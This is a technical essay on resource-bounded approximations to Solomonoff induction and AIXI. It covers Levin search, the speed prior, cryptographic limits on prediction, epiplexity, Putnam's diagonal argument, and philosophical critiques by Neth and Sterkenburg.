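There are about 10^30 possible programs of 100 bits. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, about as fast as today's largest supercomputers, would need about 40,000 years to run one step of each. Each extra bit doubles the number of programs, so a computer a million times faster could cover programs only 20 bits longer in the same time.

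### Sharing time among programs

A search that gives all programs equal time spends at least half of it on the longest ones, because they are the most numerous. In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a better way to divide the time.

Levin search works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits, and a program of ℓ bits gets 2^(i − ℓ) steps. In phase 20, for instance, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 20-bit program gets one. A program that needs t steps therefore finishes in phase i if

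ℓ + log₂ t ≤ i

The left side measures how much search time a program needs. Adding one bit to the program halves its share of the time, so the search takes about twice as long to finish it. Doubling the program's running time has the same effect, and because of the logarithm, both changes increase the left side by the same amount.

In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) calculate that the first k phases take 2^(k+1) × (k − 1) + 2 steps in total. For both a 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program that runs for 32 steps, the length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps is 20, and the search finishes both within about 40 million steps.

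Levin search suits problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a number. Levin's *Notes for Miscellaneous Lectures* states that every problem of this kind has an algorithm that nobody can speed up by more than a constant factor. But the constant can be enormous. If the best factoring program is 100 bits long and takes one second to factor a number, Levin search may need 10^30 seconds or more to factor the same number.

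A predictor can't check its answer in this way, because the next symbol has not arrived. Many programs fit the past symbols but predict different future ones, so the predictor also needs a rule for choosing among the programs or averaging over them.

### AIXItl: only programs with proofs

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter described a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, now known as AIXItl. He first considered an agent that restricts its models of the environment to l bits and t steps and plans by searching every possible future. This agent would do at least as well as any other exhaustive planner whose model fits those limits. Hutter dismissed it as practically useless, since a chess program that searches exhaustively within a reasonable time plays very badly.

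AIXItl instead searches over complete agent programs of up to l bits, each allowed t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and a rating, which is an estimate of the future reward if it stays in control. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest rating.

Without further checks, a program that always output the highest possible rating would win every cycle. AIXItl therefore admits only programs for which there is a formal proof that their ratings never exceed the true expected reward under Solomonoff's mixture. Nobody can compute that reward exactly, but a program can approximate it from below, which is enough for a safe rating. The procedure is as follows:

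1. Go through every string of a chosen length and keep those that are valid proofs about some program's ratings.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Any program that has not finished gets a rating of zero.
4. Take the action with the highest rating, receive the next percept and return to step 3.

Each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. With l = 100 and t = 1 billion, that is about 10^39 steps, or 40 trillion years per action at 10^18 steps a second. The set-up, which finds the proofs, takes on the order of P × 2^P steps for proofs of P bits. For 1,000-bit proofs, that is about 10^304 steps, far more than Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations for the whole universe. Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs, so the set-up would take most of the computing time.

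AIXItl's rating in every cycle is at least as high as the rating of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. The guarantee does not cover a program that acts well but can't justify its actions with a high rating. Control can also pass from one program to another in any cycle, and Hutter points out that it is usually hard to take over another player's strategy in the middle of a chess game.

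### The speed prior

Somebody has to choose AIXItl's limits in advance. The speed prior avoids this choice by including every program and giving slow ones less weight. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed it because Solomonoff's mixture assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. It uses the phases of Levin search:

S(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−length of p) over programs p that print x in phase i)

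Up to a constant factor, this gives each program the weight 2^(−2 × length)/t, where t is the time it takes to print x. Length counts twice because a longer program both finishes in a later phase and has less weight within that phase. Filan and colleagues propose a variant that counts length only once, with weight 2^(−length)/t.

Suppose two programs print the same first 1,000 symbols and then disagree. One is 8 bits long and takes n² steps to print n symbols, and the other is 10 bits long and takes n steps. Solomonoff's mixture gives the slow program four times the weight of the fast one. The variant gives the fast program 250 times the weight of the slow one, and Schmidhuber's version gives it about 60 times the weight.

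The penalty for time adds little to the error bound. If a k-bit program prints the sequence so far in t steps, the variant's total loss is at most k + log₂ t bits, so the bound keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the running time. For a 100-bit program that takes 1,000 steps per symbol, the bound after a million symbols is 130 bits, compared with 100 for the ideal predictor. The corresponding bounds on total error are about 90 and 69.

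| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | Variant by Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in n symbols, fast deterministic source | Order of log n | Order of log n |
| Expected extra loss, fast random source | No useful bound known | At most order of √(n log n) |
| Time to compute, worst case | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time to compute if a fast program prints the sequence | Polynomial | Exponential |

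"Fast" here means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. The times are upper limits. The variant takes longer because it gives long programs more weight, so a computer has to search further before the remaining weight is negligible.

The gap in the second row comes from counting program length twice. The shortest program for a record of n coin flips usually has about n bits, so double counting gives the record a weight of about 2^(−2n), although its probability is 2^(−n). The resulting limit on loss allows an extra bit per flip, which is no better than having no limit. Filan and colleagues suspect that the variant's result for random sources does not hold for Schmidhuber's version.

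They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate either prior on every sequence. If one could, a second fast program could run that algorithm and always output the bit to which the algorithm gave the lower probability. The algorithm would then predict every bit of this sequence wrongly. But a fast program prints the sequence, so by the error bound the algorithm should make only about log n errors, which is a contradiction. Putnam's argument against computable predictors works the same way, with computability in place of polynomial time.

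The polynomial time in the table's last row also leaves out a large constant factor. In the proof, the number of steps includes a factor of 2^(2k) for a sequence with a k-bit program. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10^60.

On the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber applies the speed prior to the program of the whole universe, which he assumes to be finite. The penalty is the logarithm of the running time, so it might be small even for a whole universe. If the universe's history took the 10^120 operations that Lloyd counts, the penalty would add only about 400 bits to a program that Hutter puts at 16,000 bits or more. But Lloyd's count is for a quantum computer. If an ordinary computer needed exponentially many steps to simulate a quantum system, the penalty could reach about one bit per simulated particle.

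### A stream that only the ideal can predict

The obstacle so far has been the time it takes to try programs, which a cleverer method might avoid. Cryptography provides streams for which, as far as anyone knows, no such method exists.

A cryptographic generator stretches a short random seed into a long stream of bits. It is secure if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish its output from coin flips noticeably better than chance. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator is secure exactly when no such algorithm can predict its next bit noticeably better than by guessing. The software library JAX makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026).

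A generator whose program and seed together fill 2,000 bits prints a million bits. The table compares the ideal mixture with any feasible predictor on this output, assuming the generator is secure and leaving out constants.

| | Ideal mixture | Feasible predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Total log loss | At most 2,000 bits | About 1 million bits or more |
| Total error | At most about 1,400 | About 500,000 |
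| Wrong guesses | At most about 2,800 | About 500,000 |

The ideal predictor succeeds because its mixture contains the generator with every possible seed. A 256-bit seed has about 10^77 possible values.

Restricting the mixture to fast programs does not help. The generator runs quickly once it has its seed, so the speed prior gives it plenty of weight. If it takes 1,000 steps per bit, the variant's total loss on the million bits is at most about 2,030 bits. The speed prior would therefore predict this stream well, if anybody could compute it. The fast program exists, but finding it means finding the seed. (This is consistent with the polynomial time in the earlier table, because for a 2,000-bit program the hidden constant is 2^4000, more than enough to cover trying every seed.)

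Nobody has proved that any generator is secure. The encryption that protects online banking and private messages relies on the same kind of unproven assumption, so most computer scientists would be very surprised if no generator were secure.

### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given its output for a random input, no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example. Cryptographers can build a secure generator from any one-way function, so if one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor works for every efficient source.

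Russell Impagliazzo and Levin suggested the converse in 1990, that efficient universal prediction is possible if one-way functions do not exist. They gave neither an exact statement nor a proof. Hirahara and Nanashima gave both in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023).

One of the two proofs reduces prediction to inverting a function that takes t random bits, runs them as a program for t steps and returns the beginning of the output. This function is easy to compute, and inverting it on the data seen so far means finding a program that prints those data. If no one-way functions exist, an efficient algorithm can choose almost uniformly at random among all the inputs that fit. Shorter programs come up more often because they leave more of the t bits free, so the choice follows Solomonoff's weights. The predictor then runs the chosen program a little longer and predicts the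 next symbol it prints.

For a source with a d-bit program, it takes on the order of d/(δε²) symbols for the predicted probabilities to be within ε of the true ones at all but a fraction δ of positions. With d = 2,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 2 million symbols, up to a constant factor.

Both directions hold only on average. If one-way functions exist, a predictor must fail on the output of some generator with a random seed, but it may still predict the weather, or a generator whose seed is all zeros. If one-way functions do not exist, the 2023 predictor succeeds on most streams whose source was itself produced by an efficient process, though someone could still defeat it by hiding an unusual string in the source.

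Hirahara and Nanashima measure how unusual a string is by its computational depth, which is roughly how much longer its shortest fast description is than its shortest description of any speed. A deep string would be something like the result of a simple calculation that had run for a very long time. Their predictor's running time can grow exponentially with the depth of the source's hidden information, but efficient processes rarely produce deep strings. For a process with a time limit of about a billion steps, the chance of a depth above 50 bits is about one in a million, ignoring constants.

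*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) shows that one-way functions exist exactly when it is hard to compute, for a typical random string, the length of the shortest program that prints it within a polynomial time limit. Universal prediction is therefore feasible, in this average sense, exactly when compressing strings into their shortest such programs is.

Quantum computers may not remove the obstacle. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves that even a quantum computer cannot predict quantum data from all efficient sources on average if there are one-way puzzles, a quantum counterpart of one-way functions.

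### What an efficient universal predictor can still do

These limits apply to a predictor that must handle every efficient source. A weaker requirement is that it predict whatever some efficient algorithm can predict. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, construct such a predictor without any unproven assumption. It is a family of polynomial-time algorithms. If some polynomial-time algorithm predicts a stream of bits to a fixed accuracy, a member of the family does too.

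Each algorithm cuts the past into short blocks. It then runs random programs that can read all the earlier blocks, until one prints the part of the current block that has already arrived. That program's next bit is the prediction.

Suppose the stream alternates between 0 and 1, and 19 bits of the current block have arrived. If a 10-bit program copies the bit from two places back, it comes up about once in 1,000 tries and always matches. A program that prints random bits might come up once in eight tries, but it matches all 19 bits only about once in every 500,000 times it comes up. The first match is therefore almost certainly the copying program. The search needs at most about a million tries because the block is short, and the earlier blocks still supply information about the distant past.

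Neither this predictor nor any other efficient one does better than chance on a secure generator's output. Its running time includes a large constant from simulating a universal machine, and Hirahara and Nanashima say that the predictor may be too slow to be practical.

They also have a result closer to Solomonoff's original guarantee. If there is an efficient way to approximate the length of the shortest fast program for any string, then one efficient algorithm can predict every efficient source, including those that contain deep strings. But this assumption is false if one-way functions exist.

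### Information for a bounded observer

By the preprocessing inequality, a short rule can never add much information for the ideal. With limited computing time, preprocessing can make a great difference. Finzi and colleagues proposed two measures to describe it. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, take the program P that minimises

length(P) + expected log loss of P on the data

The length of this best program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with time T can use. The program's expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that looks random to that observer.

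For a fair coin, the best program is very short and the loss is one bit per flip. A secure generator with a random seed gives almost the same program length and loss per bit. If it produces a million bits from a 256-bit seed, the output contains at most 256 bits of randomness plus a short program for the ideal predictor, but about a million bits of randomness and almost no structure for a polynomial-time observer. The deterministic generator has greatly increased the apparent information, but none of the increase helps with prediction.

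Other rules produce structure that an observer can learn. Finzi and colleagues tested cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is black or white and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to take a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row after 48 updates. For the ideal predictor, all three rules in the table are about equally easy, because the starting row and a few bits specifying the rule determine the answer.

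| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

Under rule 54, patterns move across the row and collide. A model without enough computing time for all 48 updates can instead learn how these patterns behave, which takes a longer program than the rule itself. In another test with more computing power, a model that computed the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped, probably because the model had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. A bounded predictor may thus need a longer model than the ideal predictor for the same stream.

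Preprocessing can make a seemingly random stream predictable. Suppose the raw stream is English text encrypted with a secure cipher. For the ideal predictor, the encrypted and plain versions differ in description length by at most the length of the cipher's program and key, perhaps 2,000 bits. A feasible predictor without the key can't predict the encrypted version better than chance, but if somebody decrypts it first, an ordinary language model can predict the text well.

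How much can a rule help if it contains no secret? For a reversible rule, Finzi and colleagues give a limit on the sum of the two measures:

total for the raw stream ≤ total for the processed stream + length of the rule + constant

The inequality holds because the best program for the raw stream can do the preprocessing itself, provided the observer of that stream has enough extra time to run the rule. Preprocessing with a short, fast rule therefore saves the best program very little. Even the cipher's key would add only 256 bits to a program that contained it. The measures limit how long a program runs but do not account for how hard it is to find, which may be the main difficulty for a real predictor.

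A test with chess games illustrates the difference. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the position first. A simple rule converts one format to the other without losing information. The networks trained with the position first had a higher loss but also a higher estimated epiplexity. They later did as well as the other networks on chess puzzles and were better at judging which side was ahead. By the inequality, the best programs for the two formats should be almost equally good, so the result is about networks that must predict symbols in the order they arrive.

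Lossy preprocessing can also help. Replacing image pixels with codes for small visual patterns raised the estimated epiplexity, probably because training could then focus on larger features. This rough estimate uses published figures on how loss falls with model and dataset size. It counts the bits a network saves as its loss falls during training, a method that Finzi and colleagues describe as heuristic. They also stress that structure learned from one kind of data may be irrelevant to a particular task.

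The gain from computing new data also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A risk model can learn a good deal from the program's output about how crises unfold, but the epiplexity of that output can fall sharply for an observer who has the program's code.

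## Whether the ideal's guarantees carry over to computable approximations

A simple way to make Solomonoff induction computable is to limit the programs' length and running time. For example, a truncated predictor could try only programs of up to 30 bits and allow each a million steps per symbol. It would drop programs that contradict the data or run out of time, then average the predictions of the rest with the usual weights. If no program is left, it would give each bit probability 1/2. This takes at most about 2 × 10^15 steps per symbol, which the largest supercomputers could do in a few milliseconds.

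The ideal predictor's total error is bounded on every computable sequence. No predictor that a computer can run, including the truncated one, has this guarantee.

### A sequence that defeats Laplace's rule

Hilary Putnam published the argument for this in 1963, as a criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. In its simplest form, the argument constructs a sequence from any computable predictor. Each bit in the sequence is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability at that step, or 0 if there is a tie.

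Against Laplace's rule of succession, which uses only the counts of 0s and 1s so far, the recipe runs as follows.

| Step | 0s so far | 1s so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit supplied | Probability the rule gave to that bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
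| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

Laplace's rule fails to learn the simple repeating sequence 010101... because it never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Over 1,000 bits, its total log loss is about 1,005 bits, slightly more than the 1,000 bits lost by a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2.

Repairing the rule by mixing it half and half with a program that prints 01 repeatedly leaves it open to the same recipe, because the mixture is computable too. The mixture's first forecast for a 1 is 1/4, so the recipe supplies a 1. This eliminates the alternating program and leaves only Laplace's rule. The new sequence is 10 followed by 01 over and over.

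The same happens with the truncated predictor. The programs that predict each supplied bit hold at most half of the remaining weight, so every step removes at least half. The total weight starts at 1 or less and no program weighs less than 2^(−30), so no programs can remain after 31 bits. Every later forecast is a tie, and the recipe supplies 0s forever. A program not much longer than 31 bits can generate the resulting sequence, which is 31 particular bits followed by 0s. The ideal would soon predict it almost perfectly, while the truncated predictor loses one bit per symbol indefinitely.

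The limits could instead grow with the data, so that the predictor never runs out of programs. The recipe still gives a computable sequence, generated by the predictor's program plus a few extra instructions. The combined program has to run the whole predictor at every step, so it always needs more time than the predictor allows it. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that adding such programs to the mixture makes the predictor slower and produces a new sequence that it fails to predict.

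### Knowing when to stop

The recipe doesn't give a computable sequence when applied to the ideal, because the ideal's forecasts are only limit-computable. This means that a program can produce estimates that converge to them, but nobody can tell when an estimate is close enough. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that the forecasts can't be approximated by estimates that only rise, although M(x) can.

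Sterkenburg gives a short proof of this. If such an approximation existed, a program could write 1s and keep improving its estimate of the probability of another 1 until the estimate exceeded 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the ideal learns the all-1s sequence. Since the estimate can't fall again, the ideal's forecast must also exceed 1/2, so the program writes a 0. It then goes back to 1s and repeats the process. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the ideal is wrong at each of its infinitely many 0s. That contradicts the ideal's guarantee for computable sequences, so the approximation doesn't exist.

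Some versions of the ideal are even further from being computable. One excludes all programs that print only a finite string, and on some universal machines its forecasts aren't limit-computable.

A good answer can take extremely long to compute because the slowest programs matter. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers. The slowest machine with five internal states that eventually halts takes 47,176,870 steps. One six-state machine is known to halt only after more steps than a tower of powers of 2 whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 2s.

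If a program decides when to stop the calculation, Putnam's recipe defeats the resulting predictor. Sterkenburg considers the other possibility, that people decide in a way no program could imitate. He argues that this gives up the attraction of approximating the ideal, which was that computable means could bring it within reach.

### Neth's dilemma

Besides being incomputable, the ideal depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Suppose ten 0s have arrived, and consider just two programs. On one machine, "print 0 forever" takes 5 bits and "print ten 0s, then 1s forever" takes 15, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is a 0. Another machine could swap those lengths, making the odds 1,024 to 1 for a 1. Program lengths on the two machines differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the machines chosen.

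Defenders answer that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. If the eleventh bit is a 0, both machines drop the program that switches to 1s. If a 100-bit program lets the first machine imitate the second, the first machine's mixture can never do more than about 100 bits worse than the second's. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins also proved in 1962 that two predictors' forecasts for the whole future will merge with probability 1 if they assign probability zero to the same events. All universal mixtures meet this condition because each contains the others with some positive weight, though the theorem requires the normalised version of the mixture.

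*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that this answer conflicts with the usual answer to incomputability, which is to use an approximation. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case the theorem about merging doesn't apply.

Laplace's rule and its repaired version illustrate the problem. After 20 bits of the sequence 0101…, the repaired version gives odds of about 3.9 million to 1 that the alternation will continue forever. Laplace's rule gives endless alternation probability zero and the next bit probability 1/2. The gap widens with more data. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that this is typical. If one predictor gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability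 to their predictions moving towards complete disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

Requiring approximations to agree on what to rule out would make them all exclude some of the same computable sequences from the start. Neth points out that Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid such assumptions.

Neth also discusses a referee's objection that a person's real probabilities may be the ideal ones, and the approximation only a tool for calculating them, as an engineer uses 3.1416 for π. He replies that any physical agent can probably represent and act on only computable probabilities. The comparison with π is also weak, because the engineer knows how large the error is.

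Neth counts any computable set of probabilities as a possible approximation, so he shows only that two approximations may disagree forever. If both contain the true source, their forecasts of the next symbol will approach the source's. His dilemma is therefore serious for anyone who calls the method objective and universal, but less so for someone who expects the source to be among the models they have the computing power to run.

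### What counts as an approximation

Sterkenburg doubts that "approximation" means much here. He argues that any computable predictor is an approximation of the ideal for some choice of universal machine and cut-off. For example, a machine can be universal even if Laplace's rule has a one-bit program on it and every other source needs at least 1,000 bits. With a limit of 100 bits, the truncated predictor on this machine is exactly Laplace's rule, which can't learn that a sequence alternates. People have claimed that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, but we learn little from such a claim until somebody specifies the machine and the limits.

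Sterkenburg's other main objection is that the ideal gives little guidance on how to build approximations. Theorists recommended the ideal because it learns every computable pattern, but no computable approximation does. The theory also provides no basis for choosing which of the infinitely many ideal predictors to approximate, or for judging which approximations will do better in the near future. In his view, little remains beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

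Adding that simpler hypotheses should get more weight doesn't help, because any predictor can be described as favouring simplicity. One can always devise a code that gives short names to whatever the predictor considers likely. Sterkenburg also notes that the ideal's guarantee comes from giving every computable source some weight, and it's unclear what a preference for short programs adds. He concludes that researchers would do better to study the assumptions built into their own methods and the kinds of data those assumptions suit.

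### The ideal as a standard

Solomonoff knew that his predictor was incomputable, but in 1997 he wrote that it could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Real methods would be judged by how close they came to it, and raising the limits on program length and running time would bring them closer.

Putnam's argument shows that no single truncated predictor learns every computable sequence. But if a sequence has a program that takes a limited number of steps per symbol, every truncated predictor with high enough limits on program length and steps will learn it. For example, a predictor limited to 60-bit programs would probably learn the sequence of 31 bits followed by 0s that defeats a predictor limited to 30-bit programs. However, nobody can know in advance whether the limits are high enough for a given sequence.

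Raising the limits on a given machine is also safe for prediction. The larger predictor contains every program of the smaller one, with the same relative weights, so if we leave aside programs that stop printing, its total loss on any sequence can exceed the smaller predictor's by at most a constant. The constant is 2 bits if the smaller predictor's programs have a quarter of the larger one's total starting weight. So the theory ranks some approximations, though Sterkenburg's objection might suggest otherwise.

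Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to prefer one universal machine over another, or to choose between approximations that use the same amount of computation. For example, 2 × 10^15 steps are enough to run all programs of up to 30 bits for a million steps each, or all programs of up to 40 bits for a thousand steps each.

Sterkenburg compares the gold-standard view to ideal epistemology, which the philosopher Jennifer Carr has defended. Ideal epistemology concerns standards of rationality that no real person could meet but that people can still approach. For example, nobody can see all the logical consequences of their beliefs, but it still seems reasonable to call contradictory beliefs a defect. Likewise, the ideal predictor could show what good inference would look like without limits on computation, and researchers could aim for it. Sterkenburg grants that this may be a helpful picture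 of how machine learning has developed as computers have become more powerful. But he cautions that an ideal is a useful guide only if one can tell which steps lead towards it.

### Counting only what a rival knows in advance

Ebtekar and colleagues defend the ideal differently. They argue that no available rival can do much better, without claiming that the ideal will predict well. In the formal version of their information vantage point, the universal machine can read a stored body of data q, such as a copy of the web, without q counting toward program length. The ideal predictor for this vantage point gives each string x the probability M^q(x).

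The theorem compares this predictor with a rival whose code is p. It defines the information that p contains about the data x as the number of bits that the ideal would save by also being able to read p:

information in p about x = (loss of the ideal with q) − (loss of the ideal with q and p)

regret against the rival ≤ information in p about x + constant

An ideal predictor that can read p has a short program that runs p, so it does at most a constant worse than the rival. The ideal predictor without p therefore does worse than the rival by at most the improvement p would give it, plus that constant.

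The new bound can be much stronger than the older one, which is based on program length. Suppose a rival's code has 1,000 bits of instructions and a million random bits that it uses to make arbitrary choices. The older bound on the regret is about a million bits. The new bound is about 1,000 bits, because the random bits are unrelated to the data. A rival could beat the ideal by 500 bits if its code listed the winners of 500 evenly matched games that haven't taken place yet, but nobody could write that code except by luck.

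A second theorem makes this precise by bounding how much information about the data a short program can put into a rival it designs. On average, this is at most the program's length plus a constant, even if the program makes random choices. Applying the theorem to human engineers requires assuming that physical processes, including those in their brains, are computable.

The approach also addresses the arbitrary choice of machine. If someone has another computer or programming language, q can include it, and using it then takes only the few bits needed to point to it. A machine on which "ten 0s, then 1s" has a short description matters only to someone who already has that machine. The approach still needs a reference machine, but Ebtekar and colleagues argue that people could agree on one that keeps the constants small.

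The ideal's predictions can depend heavily on whether earlier data are put in q or in the stream. Suppose a million 0s have arrived. If they are the beginning of the stream, the ideal assigns a probability close to 1 to the next bit being a 0. If they are background information and the stream starts afresh, the probability of a 1 stays above some fixed positive level, however many 0s there were. Restarting for every new batch of data gives a separate bound for each batch, but the bound on the total regret grows with the number of batches.

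### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes a predictor with unlimited time and memory, so it can't simply be applied to one with a time limit. Ebtekar and colleagues say that the trade-off between using less time and using less data is beyond the scope of their work.

The secure generator from the previous section shows why. If a rival has the 256-bit seed, its code contains at most about 256 bits of information about the million bits of output, so the ideal's regret is at most about 256 bits. A feasible predictor without the seed has a regret of about a million bits. By the theorem's measure, the rival has very little information that the ideal couldn't compute, but a bounded predictor can't do that computation.

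A partial guarantee holds for predictors that divide their time among programs, as in Levin search. Such a predictor can compete with any other predictor that is both short and fast, but it takes exponential time, as Levin search always does.

The theorem also covers only logarithmic loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge by giving probabilities near 1/2, but many decisions require a definite guess. If we count wrong guesses instead, Putnam's recipe gives a sequence on which the ideal itself guesses every bit wrong. Over 1,000 bits it makes 1,000 mistakes, while one of the two rules "always guess 0" and "always guess 1" makes at most 500. These rules contain almost no information about the data, so the theorem's bound fails. No program can produce this sequence, so it is unlikely to arise naturally, and Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that a modified bound holds.

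### A bad machine for an agent

The choice of universal machine matters much more for an agent than for a predictor. A predictor with a poor prior can correct its mistakes because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. AIXI learns only about the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that with a badly chosen machine it may never try the actions that would correct its mistakes.

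Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", can be built around any computable rule of behaviour, such as always pulling the left lever. It includes a world that looks exactly like what AIXI would ordinarily expect as long as AIXI follows the rule, but that never gives reward again once AIXI breaks it. On a suitable universal machine, this world has a very short program, so AIXI gives it a high weight from the start.

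Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the left lever gives 0.1 on average, and the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the punishing world over the ordinary mixture. The punishing world and the mixture make the same predictions while AIXI pulls the left lever, so the odds never change. Since no reward exceeds 1, breaking the rule has an expected reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. AIXI therefore keeps pulling the left lever, even if the right one would give 1 every time. It breaks the rule only if it comes to expect less than about 0.01 from following it.

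Making the odds extreme enough brings AIXI's overall reward arbitrarily close to that of any computable rule, in every environment. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to the machine, and that no theorem can limit the effect of changing machines as one does for prediction. In another of their examples, only rewards from a fixed number of cycles count, and the machine makes the agent's actions seem irrelevant throughout, so every way of behaving counts as optimal.

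These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the choice in the second example unnatural. But the calculation with the levers works just as well for an agent that averages over two models on an ordinary computer, so it doesn't depend on incomputability. The remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would if it only maximized its expected reward. In their paper on computability, Leike and Hutter describe a limit-computable agent that does this. In any computable environment, its expected future reward, averaged over time, approaches the best possible.

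### The bound that survives

The regret bound holds for any mixture, computable or not. On every sequence, the truncated predictor's total loss is at most 30 bits greater than that of any program on its list that stays within the time limit. The bound holds even on the sequence designed to defeat the predictor, because every program on the list also predicts it badly.

Laplace's rule has a guarantee of the same kind. It is equivalent to a mixture of coins with every possible bias, and after n bits its regret against the best of them is at most log₂(n + 1). On 1,000 bits of 0101…, the best coin is a fair one, which loses 1,000 bits. The rule loses about 1,005 bits, so its regret is about 5 bits, within the limit of about 10. It still predicts the sequence badly because none of its coins can represent alternation.

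Adding a model does little harm to prediction. The half-and-half mixture of Laplace's rule and the alternating program is at most 1 bit worse than Laplace's rule alone. On 0101… the mixture's total loss is at most 1 bit, while the rule alone loses 1,005 bits over the first 1,000 symbols. The same bound holds against models chosen from knowledge of the data, even if their programs would be very long on a standard universal machine.
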